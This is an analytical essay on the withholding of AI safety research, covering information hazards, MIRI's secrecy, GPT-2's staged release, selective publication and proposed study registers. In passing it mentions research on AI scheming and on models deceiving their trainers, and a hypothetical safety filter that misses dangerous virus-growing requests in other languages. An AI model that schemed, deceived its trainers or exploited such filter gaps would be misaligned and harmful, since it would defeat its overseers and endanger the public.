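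A more serious criticism concerns research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. Transformer quotes a paper whose authors warn that a small group of worried researchers may read too much into models' odd behaviour. They compare this with ape language research about 50 years ago, when scientists who badly wanted apes to talk saw language in ambiguous gestures. They take the risk of scheming seriously and want stricter experiments.

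This closeness also makes disagreement riskier. If Mara posts a result that makes scheming look unlikely, her readers may include her next employer, the adviser to her funder and two of her housemates. Even if they are all fair, she has no separate audience whose good opinion would make up for losing theirs, whereas a chemist who annoys one group of colleagues can usually find another. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

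The field's insularity can be overstated. Outside reviewers at conferences assess much of its work, and some of its harshest critics publish on the same forums as its researchers. Self-publishing also lets researchers avoid editors who might block an unpopular paper, which must have helped when most academics thought the field was fringe. Insularity seems more likely to let weak claims go unchallenged than to keep strong ones from being published.

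### What surveys have measured

In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

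The survey came from Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, which benefits from a striking number whether or not it is accurate. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so the 82% would include an engineer who once decided not to mention that a chatbot was bad at arithmetic, as well as a researcher who hid evidence of a dangerous flaw. Speaking in a meeting is also different from publishing, since someone might keep quiet in front of her manager's manager but send him the data that evening and publish it a month later.

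The result plausibly describes how people behave at work, since most people have at some point kept a worry to themselves in a meeting, but it isn't evidence that 82% of AI risk researchers censor their research.

Nobody seems to have published a better survey of silence among AI risk researchers. The University College London survey is much larger, but it covered what worries researchers about AI rather than whether they keep quiet. A study like Kempner's survey of health researchers would be far more useful.

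Such a survey could protect respondents with a list experiment. Half of them would see four harmless statements, such as "I have worked on a public holiday", and say only how many were true of them. The other half would see the same four plus a fifth: "I have dropped a finding because of how people would react." If the first group averaged 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30% of the researchers would have dropped a finding, and nobody could tell which ones. But even with 500 people in each group, the margin of error would be roughly 12 percentage points, and it might be hard to persuade 1,000 AI risk researchers to take part.

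Preference falsification would be easier to measure. A survey could ask employees whether they want AI development to slow down, and what share of their colleagues they think want that. If 60% wanted a slowdown but the average guess was 25%, the view would be much more common than employees thought.

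## When is it right to withhold AI research?

Some researchers withhold a finding because they think publishing it would get people hurt, and sometimes they are right. Suppose a team discovers a short prompt that makes any popular chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The team can wait and still publish next year, but it cannot take the prompt back once it is published, and one reader in a million may be enough to cause a disaster.

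In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, and sometimes just from proof that something is possible. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. Attackers have a vast number of methods to choose from, so an expert who writes about the most promising one has done much of their searching for them. This weakens a common excuse for publishing, that everything in the paper is already on the internet.

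Bostrom's list of information hazards includes some that a company would be glad to cite as reasons to withhold research. An *intellectual property hazard* is the risk that a rival will obtain a firm's secrets, and an *embarrassment hazard* includes damage to a firm's reputation. By these definitions, a paper showing that a chatbot gives bad medical advice is an information hazard for the company that sells the chatbot. Bostrom was cataloguing harms, not recommending secrecy, and he warned that policies to restrict information "have often served special interests". Anyone who calls a finding an information hazard should therefore have to say whom it would harm.

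### When anyone can publish

The case for restraint gets stronger when several teams make the same discovery. Suppose five teams independently find a dangerous result, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 67%. With ten teams, it is about 89%. This can happen even if no team is selfish or careless, because the most optimistic team determines whether the result is released. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

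The reverse happens when any one person can block a release. In the table, five hypothetical judges each have a 20% chance of mistaking a dangerous result for a harmless one and the same chance of making the opposite mistake.

| Who decides | Chance that a dangerous result gets out | Chance that a harmless result stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of the five can publish | 67% | 0.03% |
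| Any one of the five can block | 0.03% | 67% |
| A majority of the five | 6% | 6% |

A company's internal review often most resembles a system in which any one reviewer can block publication, because several departments may each be able to stop a paper. Such a company will rarely release dangerous research, but it will withhold a lot of harmless work even if every reviewer is honest.

A majority vote does much better, but the teams have to know about each other, and describing the finding to the other voters may spread it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a team that can't consult anyone should allow for the possibility that it is the most optimistic of the group. In one version of their model, four such teams should each go ahead only if the benefit seems to outweigh the harm by at least one standard deviation of the error in their estimates.

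The 67% also depends on the teams making independent mistakes. If all five trained in the same few laboratories and tend to make the same mistakes, the figure falls towards 20%.

History provides a more serious objection to deferring to the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might not be better off if everyone had always deferred. They suggest that people remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that scholars in past centuries deferred too much for other reasons, so a push towards acting alone did them good. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this admission.

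Whether more deference would help probably depends on where a researcher works. An academic who wins prizes for being first has a strong reason to publish. An employee of an AI company could lose her job and shares if she publishes without permission, so she is already much more cautious than researchers are in the model.

### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) withheld its research earlier and more thoroughly than most. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced that most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because the release would make AI safer. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about misuse.

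Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain why publishing safety research could be dangerous. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation, and discovering it would not help anyone do ordinary calculations faster. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning. If MIRI's ideas about making AI safe were like interval arithmetic, it should share them as widely as possible, but if they were like probability theory, publishing them might speed up the dangerous systems that MIRI wanted to prevent. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of idea MIRI had, so he favoured long delays before publishing.

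This argument is too broad, because it is a reason to hide almost any deep idea, and a stronger reason the deeper the idea is. It also provides no way to decide when the delay should end.

Soares openly gave other reasons too. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time, few outsiders found them useful, and MIRI's researchers reported thinking more freely when everyone knew that nothing would leave the room. A study of the US Federal Reserve, cited by Bostrom, lends some support to that last claim. It found that members of the Fed's main committee voiced less dissent after detailed transcripts began to be published. Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder to work with outside researchers on the same problems, and called this "a real cost".

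Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the main secret project had "largely failed". He was unsure whether the institute had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong, but he did not blame secrecy. Outside critics might have helped to settle the question, but they couldn't examine the work. Before that update, outsiders could not easily have told whether MIRI was withholding something dangerous or had little to show. MIRI also warned that its published research was unrepresentative of the whole.

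In the comments on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, members of a later team at MIRI said they had kept ideas to themselves in case the ideas reached OpenAI and sped up its work. One member concluded that the team hadn't had enough evidence for this fear and "should have shared more". A rough estimate in the comments put the chance that the team's way of thinking was useful at 15%, and the chance that it would spread at 15% to 50%, depending on how freely the team talked. Together these give a risk of about 2% to 8%. The earlier estimate of usefulness had been 45%, which made the risk three times as high. Soares replied that thinking an idea might speed up AI is very different from being confident that it would.

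Those numbers are little better than guesses, but colleagues can dispute them much more easily than a general sense that sharing is dangerous. One commenter had heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms were "fairly paralyzing" for some people.

MIRI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, continued to support it despite its secrecy, giving it $4.38 million in 2020. But a critic commenting on *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser* objected that ordinary donors could not judge work they weren't allowed to see, and proposed that MIRI at least report how many hours it had spent on each secret project. An employee replied that MIRI published no full list of its work because it wanted the freedom to try odd things without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI.

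It is unclear whether MIRI ever formally ended the policy. By the start of 2024, it had become more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time. Its top priority was talking to the public and changing government policy, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

### GPT-2 and the rules for weapons and software flaws

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

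*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the reaction to the delayed release of GPT-2. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised the delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a similar model in full, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that this was a reason for openness, because researchers needed the models to build defences. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own copy of GPT-2 to show that a malicious person could do the same. One of them pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

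The delay may have helped, and hidden misuse is hard to count, so the lack of visible misuse doesn't show that the delay was pointless. But the students' copy shows that a staged release may protect people only briefly when others can afford to repeat the work. To OpenAI's credit, it named the harm it feared, published a paper about the model, and released the full model within nine months.

Researchers who find a software flaw usually delay publishing it to give the maker time to fix it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, allows 90 days. OpenAI's June 2025 policy for flaws it finds in other people's software sets no fixed deadline by default. A flexible deadline is easier on volunteers who maintain software in their spare time, but it also lets large companies leave their customers exposed for longer.

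Disclosure works differently in biology than in software because nobody can send out a patch for a biological virus. When AI companies release a model, they often publish its scores on tests of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, but keep the most dangerous questions and answers private. This protects the public, though outsiders can't check whether the questions were hard enough.

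In May 2024, Britain's AI institute published results on chemistry and biology for five models that the public was already using, but identified the models only by colour. Hiding the names may have kept someone planning a poisoning from learning which model to use. It also spared the companies embarrassment and prevented their customers from knowing which results applied to the models they used.

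### A survey and a proposal for compulsory review

Many AI researchers accept some kind of check before publication. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung et al., IJCAI 2022) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 524 who replied, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review" of work that might do harm, though only 20% agreed strongly.

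The survey question described a strong norm or policy of having informed and serious discussions about the ethics of publishing. It did not mention a power to refuse publication, so the answers don't show support for letting employers block papers. Only 17% of the researchers contacted replied, and those in industry were less likely to reply. They answered in September and October 2019, during the argument over GPT-2, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion now.

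Most of the researchers (84%) thought that authors must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought that authors must always share the trained model. Many of them would therefore probably have accepted what OpenAI did with GPT-2, but not a policy like MIRI's.

Scher (2026) goes much further in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, written at MIRI, by proposing compulsory review. Scher assumes that governments have agreed to halt the development of superintelligence and considers how they could check that everyone is complying. Two of the paper's 28 suggestions are that organisations doing high-risk research should register their plans before they start and submit results to inspectors before publishing, perhaps with software doing the first check. Scher cites the American laws on secret patents and nuclear weapon designs as precedents.

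Scher does not propose compulsory review outside such a treaty, and leaves open which research the treaty would forbid. Choosing what to forbid is the hardest part, because a study of how a model deceives its trainers may also explain how to train a better model. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the 28 measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

Compulsory review would also miss the people it most needs to catch, because they would not submit their work. Scher cites an estimate that developers made about half of the innovations behind two leading models using fewer than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, too few for any known method to detect reliably. Review would mostly slow down people who obey the law, including safety researchers. It might still be worthwhile under a treaty, if keeping methods from spreading openly gained enough time.

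### Does publishing help attackers or defenders?

Supporters of openness argue that defenders can't guard against a danger they haven't heard of, and that attackers will discover it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe break this argument into parts that can be checked for a particular paper.

How much a paper helps attackers depends partly on whether they would get the knowledge without it and whether they could use it. A state intelligence service may already know everything in the paper, and an amateur may not understand it. Publication most helps attackers who can follow a method but could not have invented it.

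To judge whether publishing a paper would help defenders, one can ask whether it would tell them anything new, how many more people would work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how hard it would be to put in place everywhere. Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders, since the maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user overnight. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to give up master keys.

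Many misuses of AI exploit weaknesses that are harder to fix than software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no patch can change that habit. Software that detects fakes might help, but someone would have to run it on everyone's calls, and attackers can use a detector to find out which fakes get through. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

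They also reject the argument that somebody else will publish soon anyway. If every team reasons like this, everyone publishes. They suggest that a researcher ask which decision she would want the whole field to make.

That is a good answer only to a rival who shares her concerns. The paper dates from 2020, before AI models could do much research themselves. If one company's model makes a discovery this year, other companies' models may be able to make it a few months later, whatever those companies think about restraint. Secrecy can still give defenders time to prepare, but they need to know roughly what to prepare for.

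Shevlane and Dafoe considered only deliberate misuse, and left out the general benefits of open science. A lot of AI risk research is of no use to attackers, such as a forecast of job losses, a measurement of how much water a data centre uses, or a study showing that a chatbot misunderstands people who write in poor English. Withholding such findings leaves the workers, councils and patients who need them unprotected.

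Openness also lets others correct mistakes. If a company says that its model is too dangerous to describe, or safe for reasons it can't disclose, outsiders have to take its word, as they did with much of METR's redacted report on Anthropic.

### Telling a safety reason from a convenient one

People who withhold research for a bad reason may sincerely believe they have a good one. In a 2023 paper on censorship by scientists, Clark and colleagues argued that scientists often suppress work to protect themselves, but also out of kindness to colleagues or concern for vulnerable groups. Even well-intentioned people can misjudge how much harm research will do. In *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence*, also from 2023, Clark and other colleagues asked American adults to predict how people would react to controversial findings in behavioural science. Participants consistently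 overestimated harmful reactions and underestimated helpful ones, even when they could earn money by being accurate.

That evidence doesn't carry over directly to weapons, where one harmful reaction may be enough. But it is a good reason to look at how a decision was made as well as at the decision-maker's sincerity. Five questions help:

- Has someone named the hazard, including who could do what with the finding?
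- Did they remove only the dangerous detail?
- Did someone without a stake in the answer decide?
- Is there a date on which the restriction ends or somebody reviews it?
- Would they have withheld an equally detailed result that made the organisation look good?

Suppose a researcher named Mara tests a filter meant to stop her company's chatbot from helping people grow dangerous viruses. The filter blocks 98% of dangerous requests in English but only 70% in three other languages. Her draft includes these figures, the requests she used and the answers that got through. The head of product withholds the whole paper, citing "biosecurity", two months after the company advertised the 98% figure.

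"Biosecurity" names a subject but doesn't identify a hazard. The chatbot's answers are an obvious hazard because someone might follow them. The 70% figure is a smaller and different hazard, an attention hazard, because it would encourage attackers to try other languages. If describing a hazard publicly would create it, the company can describe it to a reviewer in confidence.

Separating the two hazards makes it fairly easy to see what to cut. The paper could leave out the requests, the answers and the names of the three languages, and still report that the filter misses 30% of dangerous requests in some languages. A similar plan failed with the bird flu papers because hundreds of scientists needed the missing details, but here only the company's engineers and perhaps a few government testers need them.

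The head of product shouldn't make this decision, because a bad result could delay a launch. One former OpenAI employee told Transformer that most comments on papers from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than its rigour or merit. Mara isn't neutral either, because she wants a publication. Bostrom notes that scholars tend to overvalue their own field, and raises the possibility of bringing in outsiders. A biologist from another institution, who understands the danger and owns no shares in the company, would be a better judge than Mara or the head of product.

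The filter's weakness can be fixed, so the company could set a date, say 60 days away, for publishing the names of the languages. The chatbot's answers will be just as dangerous in ten years, so the company can reasonably keep them secret indefinitely, with a yearly review in case the facts change.

The advertisement is the most damaging evidence. In it, the company published a filter success rate of 98%, yet it withheld one of 70%. Neither figure tells anyone how to grow a virus, and if the company thinks success rates help attackers, it should have withheld both. The company is right to keep the answers secret, but it has used its good reason for doing so as cover for withholding the 70% figure, which it should have published.

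These questions are less useful when revealing that a result exists would be dangerous. This may be true of the code-breaking discoveries for which Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding even the exact dates. In such cases there may be no harmless part to publish, and outsiders can't compare the result with a flattering one they have never seen. They must rely on the judge, who needs full access to the work, her own reputation at stake, and permission to tell the public if she disagrees.

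## What does withheld research cost the field's shared knowledge?

A company that withholds a finding can still act on it, but everyone else has to do without it. They lose something even when the company was right to withhold it.

### A hundred studies

Suppose a company runs 100 internal studies of its chatbot, each testing for one kind of harm to users. Forty find harm. The company publishes 80% of the studies that found no harm and 30% of those that did.

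| | No harm found | Harm found | Share that found harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Published | 48 | 12 | 20% |
| Unpublished | 12 | 28 | 70% |

Readers see 60 studies, 12 of which report harm, and infer a rate of 20% when the true rate is 40%. They are misled even though nobody has lied and every published study is correct. More research would not correct the error if the company published it at the same rates. With 1,000 studies run, readers would see 600 and still infer 20%, but with much more confidence.

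A biased record can lead to bad policy. Suppose a senator would support compulsory testing if more than a quarter of studies found harm. If enough of the studies that found harm are withheld, the share among published studies could fall below a quarter, and the senator would vote against testing.

Withholding research also makes people repeat work. If a company finds that a promising way to catch chatbots lying doesn't work, but doesn't publish this, four rivals may each spend six months learning the same thing. Medicine has had this problem. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, reports that when Ebola broke out in West Africa in 2014, scientists found that missing information from past clinical trials made testing treatments much less efficient. A 2017 review of Ebola trials on the world's largest trial register found that none had summary results posted there, though results for 30 were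 overdue.

Fewer people also check unpublished work for errors. Some of the 28 withheld findings of harm may be wrong. If the company had published them, an outside statistician might have caught a mistake and saved the company a year of work on a problem that didn't exist.

Selective publication makes people distrust sound results. Suppose that 40% of chatbots are harmful, and that a harmful one has a 10% chance of passing a safety test while a harmless one has a 90% chance. If a company runs one test and reports a pass, the chance that its chatbot is harmful falls from 40% to about 7%. If it runs ten independent versions of the test and reports only one that the chatbot passed, the chance falls only to about 30%. Readers who see a single pass can't tell whether the company ran one test or ten, so they trust the first company's result less than they should.

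### What silence reveals

Readers can sometimes learn from a missing paper. Suppose an outside researcher knows that the company studied whether its chatbot worsens eating disorders, but finds no published result. Before looking, she would have put the chance of harm at 40%. Since 28 of the company's 40 unpublished studies found harm, she should now put it at 70%.

Usually she won't know that the study exists. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that the company ever ran it, she can work through 100 such questions:

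- The company never studies 50 of them, and the chatbot does harm in 20 of those.
- It studies the other 50 and publishes 30 results.
- It withholds the remaining 20 results, 14 of which found harm.

She therefore finds nothing on 70 questions, and the chatbot does harm in 34 of them, or about 49%. Finding nothing has raised her estimate by only nine percentage points, compared with 30 when she knew about the study. If she thought there was a 10% chance that the company had run it, her estimate would rise only from 40% to 41%. A company can therefore protect itself quite well by keeping its list of studies secret, even if it never misstates a result.

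Economists have studied a version of this problem, mostly in the context of sellers and investors. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that buyers can force a seller to reveal almost everything by assuming the worst about whatever the seller does not disclose.

Suppose five AI companies take the same safety test and score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. They can keep their scores private but can't fake them. If all five stay silent, customers assume each scored the average of 60. The companies with 80 and 100 look worse than they are, so they publish. The average among the silent companies is now 40, so the company with 60 publishes too. That lowers the average to 30, so the company with 40 publishes. Only the company with 20 is still silent, and everyone can work out its score.

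Economists call this process *unravelling*. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) gives the conditions for it to run to completion: disclosure must have no downside for the seller, and everyone must know that the seller has the information. AI companies often don't meet the first condition, because publishing a paper may reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. If a company has a good reason to keep some harmless-looking results private, its silence is weaker evidence of harm.

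Customers must also draw the right conclusion, and many don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game in a laboratory. Players with information revealed it only when it was favourable. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. People reading about AI safety rarely get that feedback, because nobody tells them afterwards what the missing study found.

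The condition that matters most for AI research is that everyone knows the information exists. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examined why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move their company's share price without helping a competitor. One reason he considered is that investors may not know whether the manager has a forecast. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains, a manager with a bad forecast can then pretend to have none, and a manager who has no forecast can't prove it.

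In the example with five scores, suppose each company has only a 50% chance of having taken the test, and customers can't tell which ones did. A silent company may be hiding a bad score, or it may be an average company that never took the test. If the companies that scored 20 and 40 stay silent, customers should value a silent company at about 51. The company that scored 60 still gains by publishing, but the company that scored 40 would lose, so unravelling stops there and the two least safe companies can hide among those that never took the test.

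### Antidepressants

Nobody can fill in the first table for a real AI company, but researchers have filled one in for antidepressants. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) any trial it intends to use to support its application. It must say in advance what it will measure and how it will analyse it, then submit the results and raw data, so the FDA knows about the trials that went badly.

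For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article on each trial.

| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with it | Published as positive anyway | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
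| Positive | 38 | 37 | | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full data did, though the drugs still beat the placebo on average in the FDA's data.

These publication rates were more lopsided than those in the invented example. Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 had negative or questionable results, so a doctor who knew of a trial but couldn't find an article about it could have been almost certain that it had not gone well. Most doctors, however, had no list of the trials and could infer very little from the missing articles.

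The 11 trials that authors published as positive would have been even harder to detect. Each had failed on the outcome it was designed to measure, but its article highlighted a different result instead. Nine of the articles left out the original outcome. Only someone with the plan written before the trial could see that the authors had switched outcomes.

Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies had not submitted the bad results, journals had rejected them, or both. An AI company accused of withholding papers might fairly point out that journals and conferences also prefer exciting results, but a company with its own website can publish unexciting ones there.

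Reporting bias affects more than antidepressant research. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples in 40 medical conditions and around 50 treatments. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* followed 105 antidepressant trials and found five articles that reported a disappointing result in the text but concluded in the abstract, which is all that many people read, that the treatment worked.

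### What trial registration has changed

The FDA's files were not much use to ordinary readers, so reformers pushed for public registers. The US government launched ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the following year registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post results.

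Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 study by examining 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Companies and authors had reported 47% of the unfavourable trials accurately, up from 11% for the older drugs. They had exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit half as much as the older drugs'. For the two newest drugs, the published record matched the FDA's.

In Turner and colleagues' list of trials, all 22 with a number in a public register led to some kind of publication, whereas six of the eight without one did not. This could be because registration makes results harder to withhold, but the unregistered trials may just have been older, from a time when companies withheld more. Five of the six unpublished trials also concerned a single drug, vilazodone. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but note that lawsuits and bad publicity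 might have produced much of it anyway.

Many organisations still break the rules. The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. In March it sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials. Some of these trials had public funding, so commercial secrecy can't explain every missing result.

The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, but it has been reluctant to do so. By the time of the 2022 study, it had let more than $5 billion in potential fines go uncollected. Its latest formal letters, in October 2026, went to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, as reported by Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*. The FDA does not publicly track who is complying, so researchers at Oxford do it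 instead, on the website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*

Europe has a similar problem. Since 2022, its law has required a summary of clinical trial results and another for lay readers. Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the first study of compliance, which found that fewer than half of the trials due to post results had done so fully and on time. That figure overstates the secrecy, because it counts a company that posted its scientific results but forgot the lay summary as a failure. But other companies uploaded summaries with no outcome data or redacted the data. The European Medicines Agency has promised better guidance and monitoring, according to TranspariMED's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*.

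### What a register of AI safety studies would need

A register would help AI research for the same reason. If outsiders knew which studies a company had started, the researcher in the earlier example could raise their estimate from 49% to 70% when no result appeared, and the company would have a reason to publish.

Disclosing even just the number of studies run would help. If readers of the 60 published studies knew that the company had run 100, they would know that between 12% and 52% had found harm, depending on the results of the 40 unpublished ones. The range is wide, but knowing it would discourage readers from treating the published rate of 20% as a neutral estimate.

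In *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009) used a mathematical model to predict how drug companies would respond to trial registers. Companies would ignore a voluntary register because it gives them no advantage. A compulsory register would not end selective reporting by itself, since readers couldn't tell whether an unpublished study was negative or inconclusive. Adding a voluntary database of results would solve this. Companies would post inconclusive results to avoid seeming to have negative ones, so readers could assume that any result not posted was negative.

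Drug trials are much easier to register than AI safety studies. A trial takes years, needs patients and has an obvious start. An AI engineer can run hundreds of small tests in an afternoon, and a rule that covered all of them would fill the registry with trivial entries. A workable rule might cover only studies that test a released model for a fixed list of harms and take more than a certain amount of staff time. Companies would then have some incentive to split large studies into small ones, so someone would have to check for this.

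Each study's entry would need to state the question, the model version and the main measure before anyone knew the result. Otherwise a company could switch to a measure that looked better, as happened in the 11 antidepressant articles. Results would also have to appear sooner than the year that American law allows for drug trials, since the company may have replaced the model by then.

Some study plans would reveal trade secrets or suggest a method of attack. A company could keep such a plan private and post a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text that nobody can turn back into the text. When the company published the study, anyone could check that the plan matched the fingerprint. Until then, outsiders would see a fingerprint without a result. For the few subjects where revealing that a study exists would be dangerous, the company could register it privately with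 a government institute that has security clearances.

The hardest requirement to meet is a penalty for not complying. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, and medical journals could refuse to publish unregistered trials. AI companies don't need to publish in journals, and most can release a product without anyone's approval. Governments could buy only from companies that register their studies, and evaluators could ask for the list of studies before agreeing to review a company's safety claims. American and European experience suggests that without enforcement, many results would still be missing.

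More than 300 journals in various fields now offer Registered Reports, and conferences could do the same without any new law. Reviewers judge the question and the method before the study begins, and the journal makes a preliminary decision to publish. Nobody knows the results yet, so they can't bias the editors or reviewers, though an employer could still withdraw the paper.

### What companies and universities write about

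Without a register, people who want to know what AI companies are holding back often compare company papers with university papers. Strauss and colleagues used an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 on generative AI. Safety and reliability papers made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'.

Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Papers on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. The table shows some narrower topics and also gives each group's papers as a share of everything it published on generative AI.

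| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Auditing and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

If companies had written about misinformation as often as universities, they would have published about 23 papers instead of 8. The counts don't show why the other 15 are missing. Managers may have blocked them, researchers may have dropped them after a discouraging conversation, or perhaps nobody wanted to write them. Research that OpenAI reportedly gave low priority would leave the same kind of gap, whether or not anyone had finished a paper.

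Companies and universities have ordinary reasons to study different things. A company training a model needs alignment research to make it usable, while a political scientist may have studied misinformation for years before chatbots existed. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and the influence of people who worry about existential risk and so look for danger in the model itself. Someone who sincerely holds that view will neglect misinformation without any pressure from a manager.

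Relative to their output, companies wrote about false statements and coding errors twice as often as universities, even though chatbots that make things up embarrass their makers and have led to lawsuits. Suppression alone doesn't explain this row either. Companies probably study these faults because fixing them would improve the product. They seem keener to study faults they can profit from fixing than harms that customers don't notice or that fall on other people.

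The public is equally uninformed whether a study was buried or never done, but the remedies differ. A register would expose buried studies but wouldn't help with those nobody began. To address the missing studies, Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders access to records of how people use AI products. Academics with verified identities would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies would need some legal protection in return, because the same records could be used against them in court.

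Companies' publishing choices matter more because other researchers cite their papers more often, an average of 78 times each in the sample compared with 22 for university papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. The real gap is probably wider, since the data seem to omit one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations.

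Suppose that universities publish everything they find and report harm in 40% of studies, while companies publish selectively and report it in 20%. Companies wrote about 30% of the papers in the sample, so counting every paper equally would give a harm rate of 34%. But company papers received about 60% of the citations, so weighting papers by citations would give 28%. Industrial selection could lower both figures further by reducing the share of university papers that report harm.

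### What withholding buys

If one of the 28 withheld studies contains a working recipe for a pathogen, keeping that study secret could easily do more good than publishing the other 27. But the danger of that one study is no reason to withhold the others.

Company funding is the more general benefit. Most outsiders can't study an unreleased model or a million private conversations, so much of this research would not exist if companies didn't pay for it. In the invented example, the public has 12 findings of harm that it would otherwise lack. Outsiders can't correct for the bias because they don't know the company's publication rates. If they did, they could divide 48 by 0.8 and 12 by 0.3 to recover the original 60 and 40.

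Forcing companies to publish might also lead them to run fewer studies. Suppose a study costs $2 million and has a 60% chance of a good result, which would be worth $5 million to the company. A bad result would cost it $4 million if published. A company that can withhold bad results gains $1 million on average from running the study. A company that must publish loses $600,000 on average, so it won't run the study. Dahm and colleagues found the same deterrent effect in their model, but also a way to avoid it. If readers expect a company to have done a study and assume the worst when they see no result, the company also loses by not running it. This works only if readers can predict which studies a company ought to have run.

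The deterrent would have to be very strong to leave the public worse informed. If compulsory publication made Mara's company run half as many studies, readers would see 50, and 20 of those would report harm. They would see more findings of harm than the 12 they see now, and in the right proportion. The company would have to abandon more than 70% of its studies before readers saw fewer than 12 findings of harm. But it would probably abandon the studies most likely to embarrass it, which would lower that threshold and bring back some of the bias.

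Users could still lose if the company runs fewer studies, because it can fix a harm it has found without telling anyone. With 100 studies it knows of 40 harms, and with 50 it knows of 20. How much users lose depends on how often companies fix problems that nobody outside has heard of.
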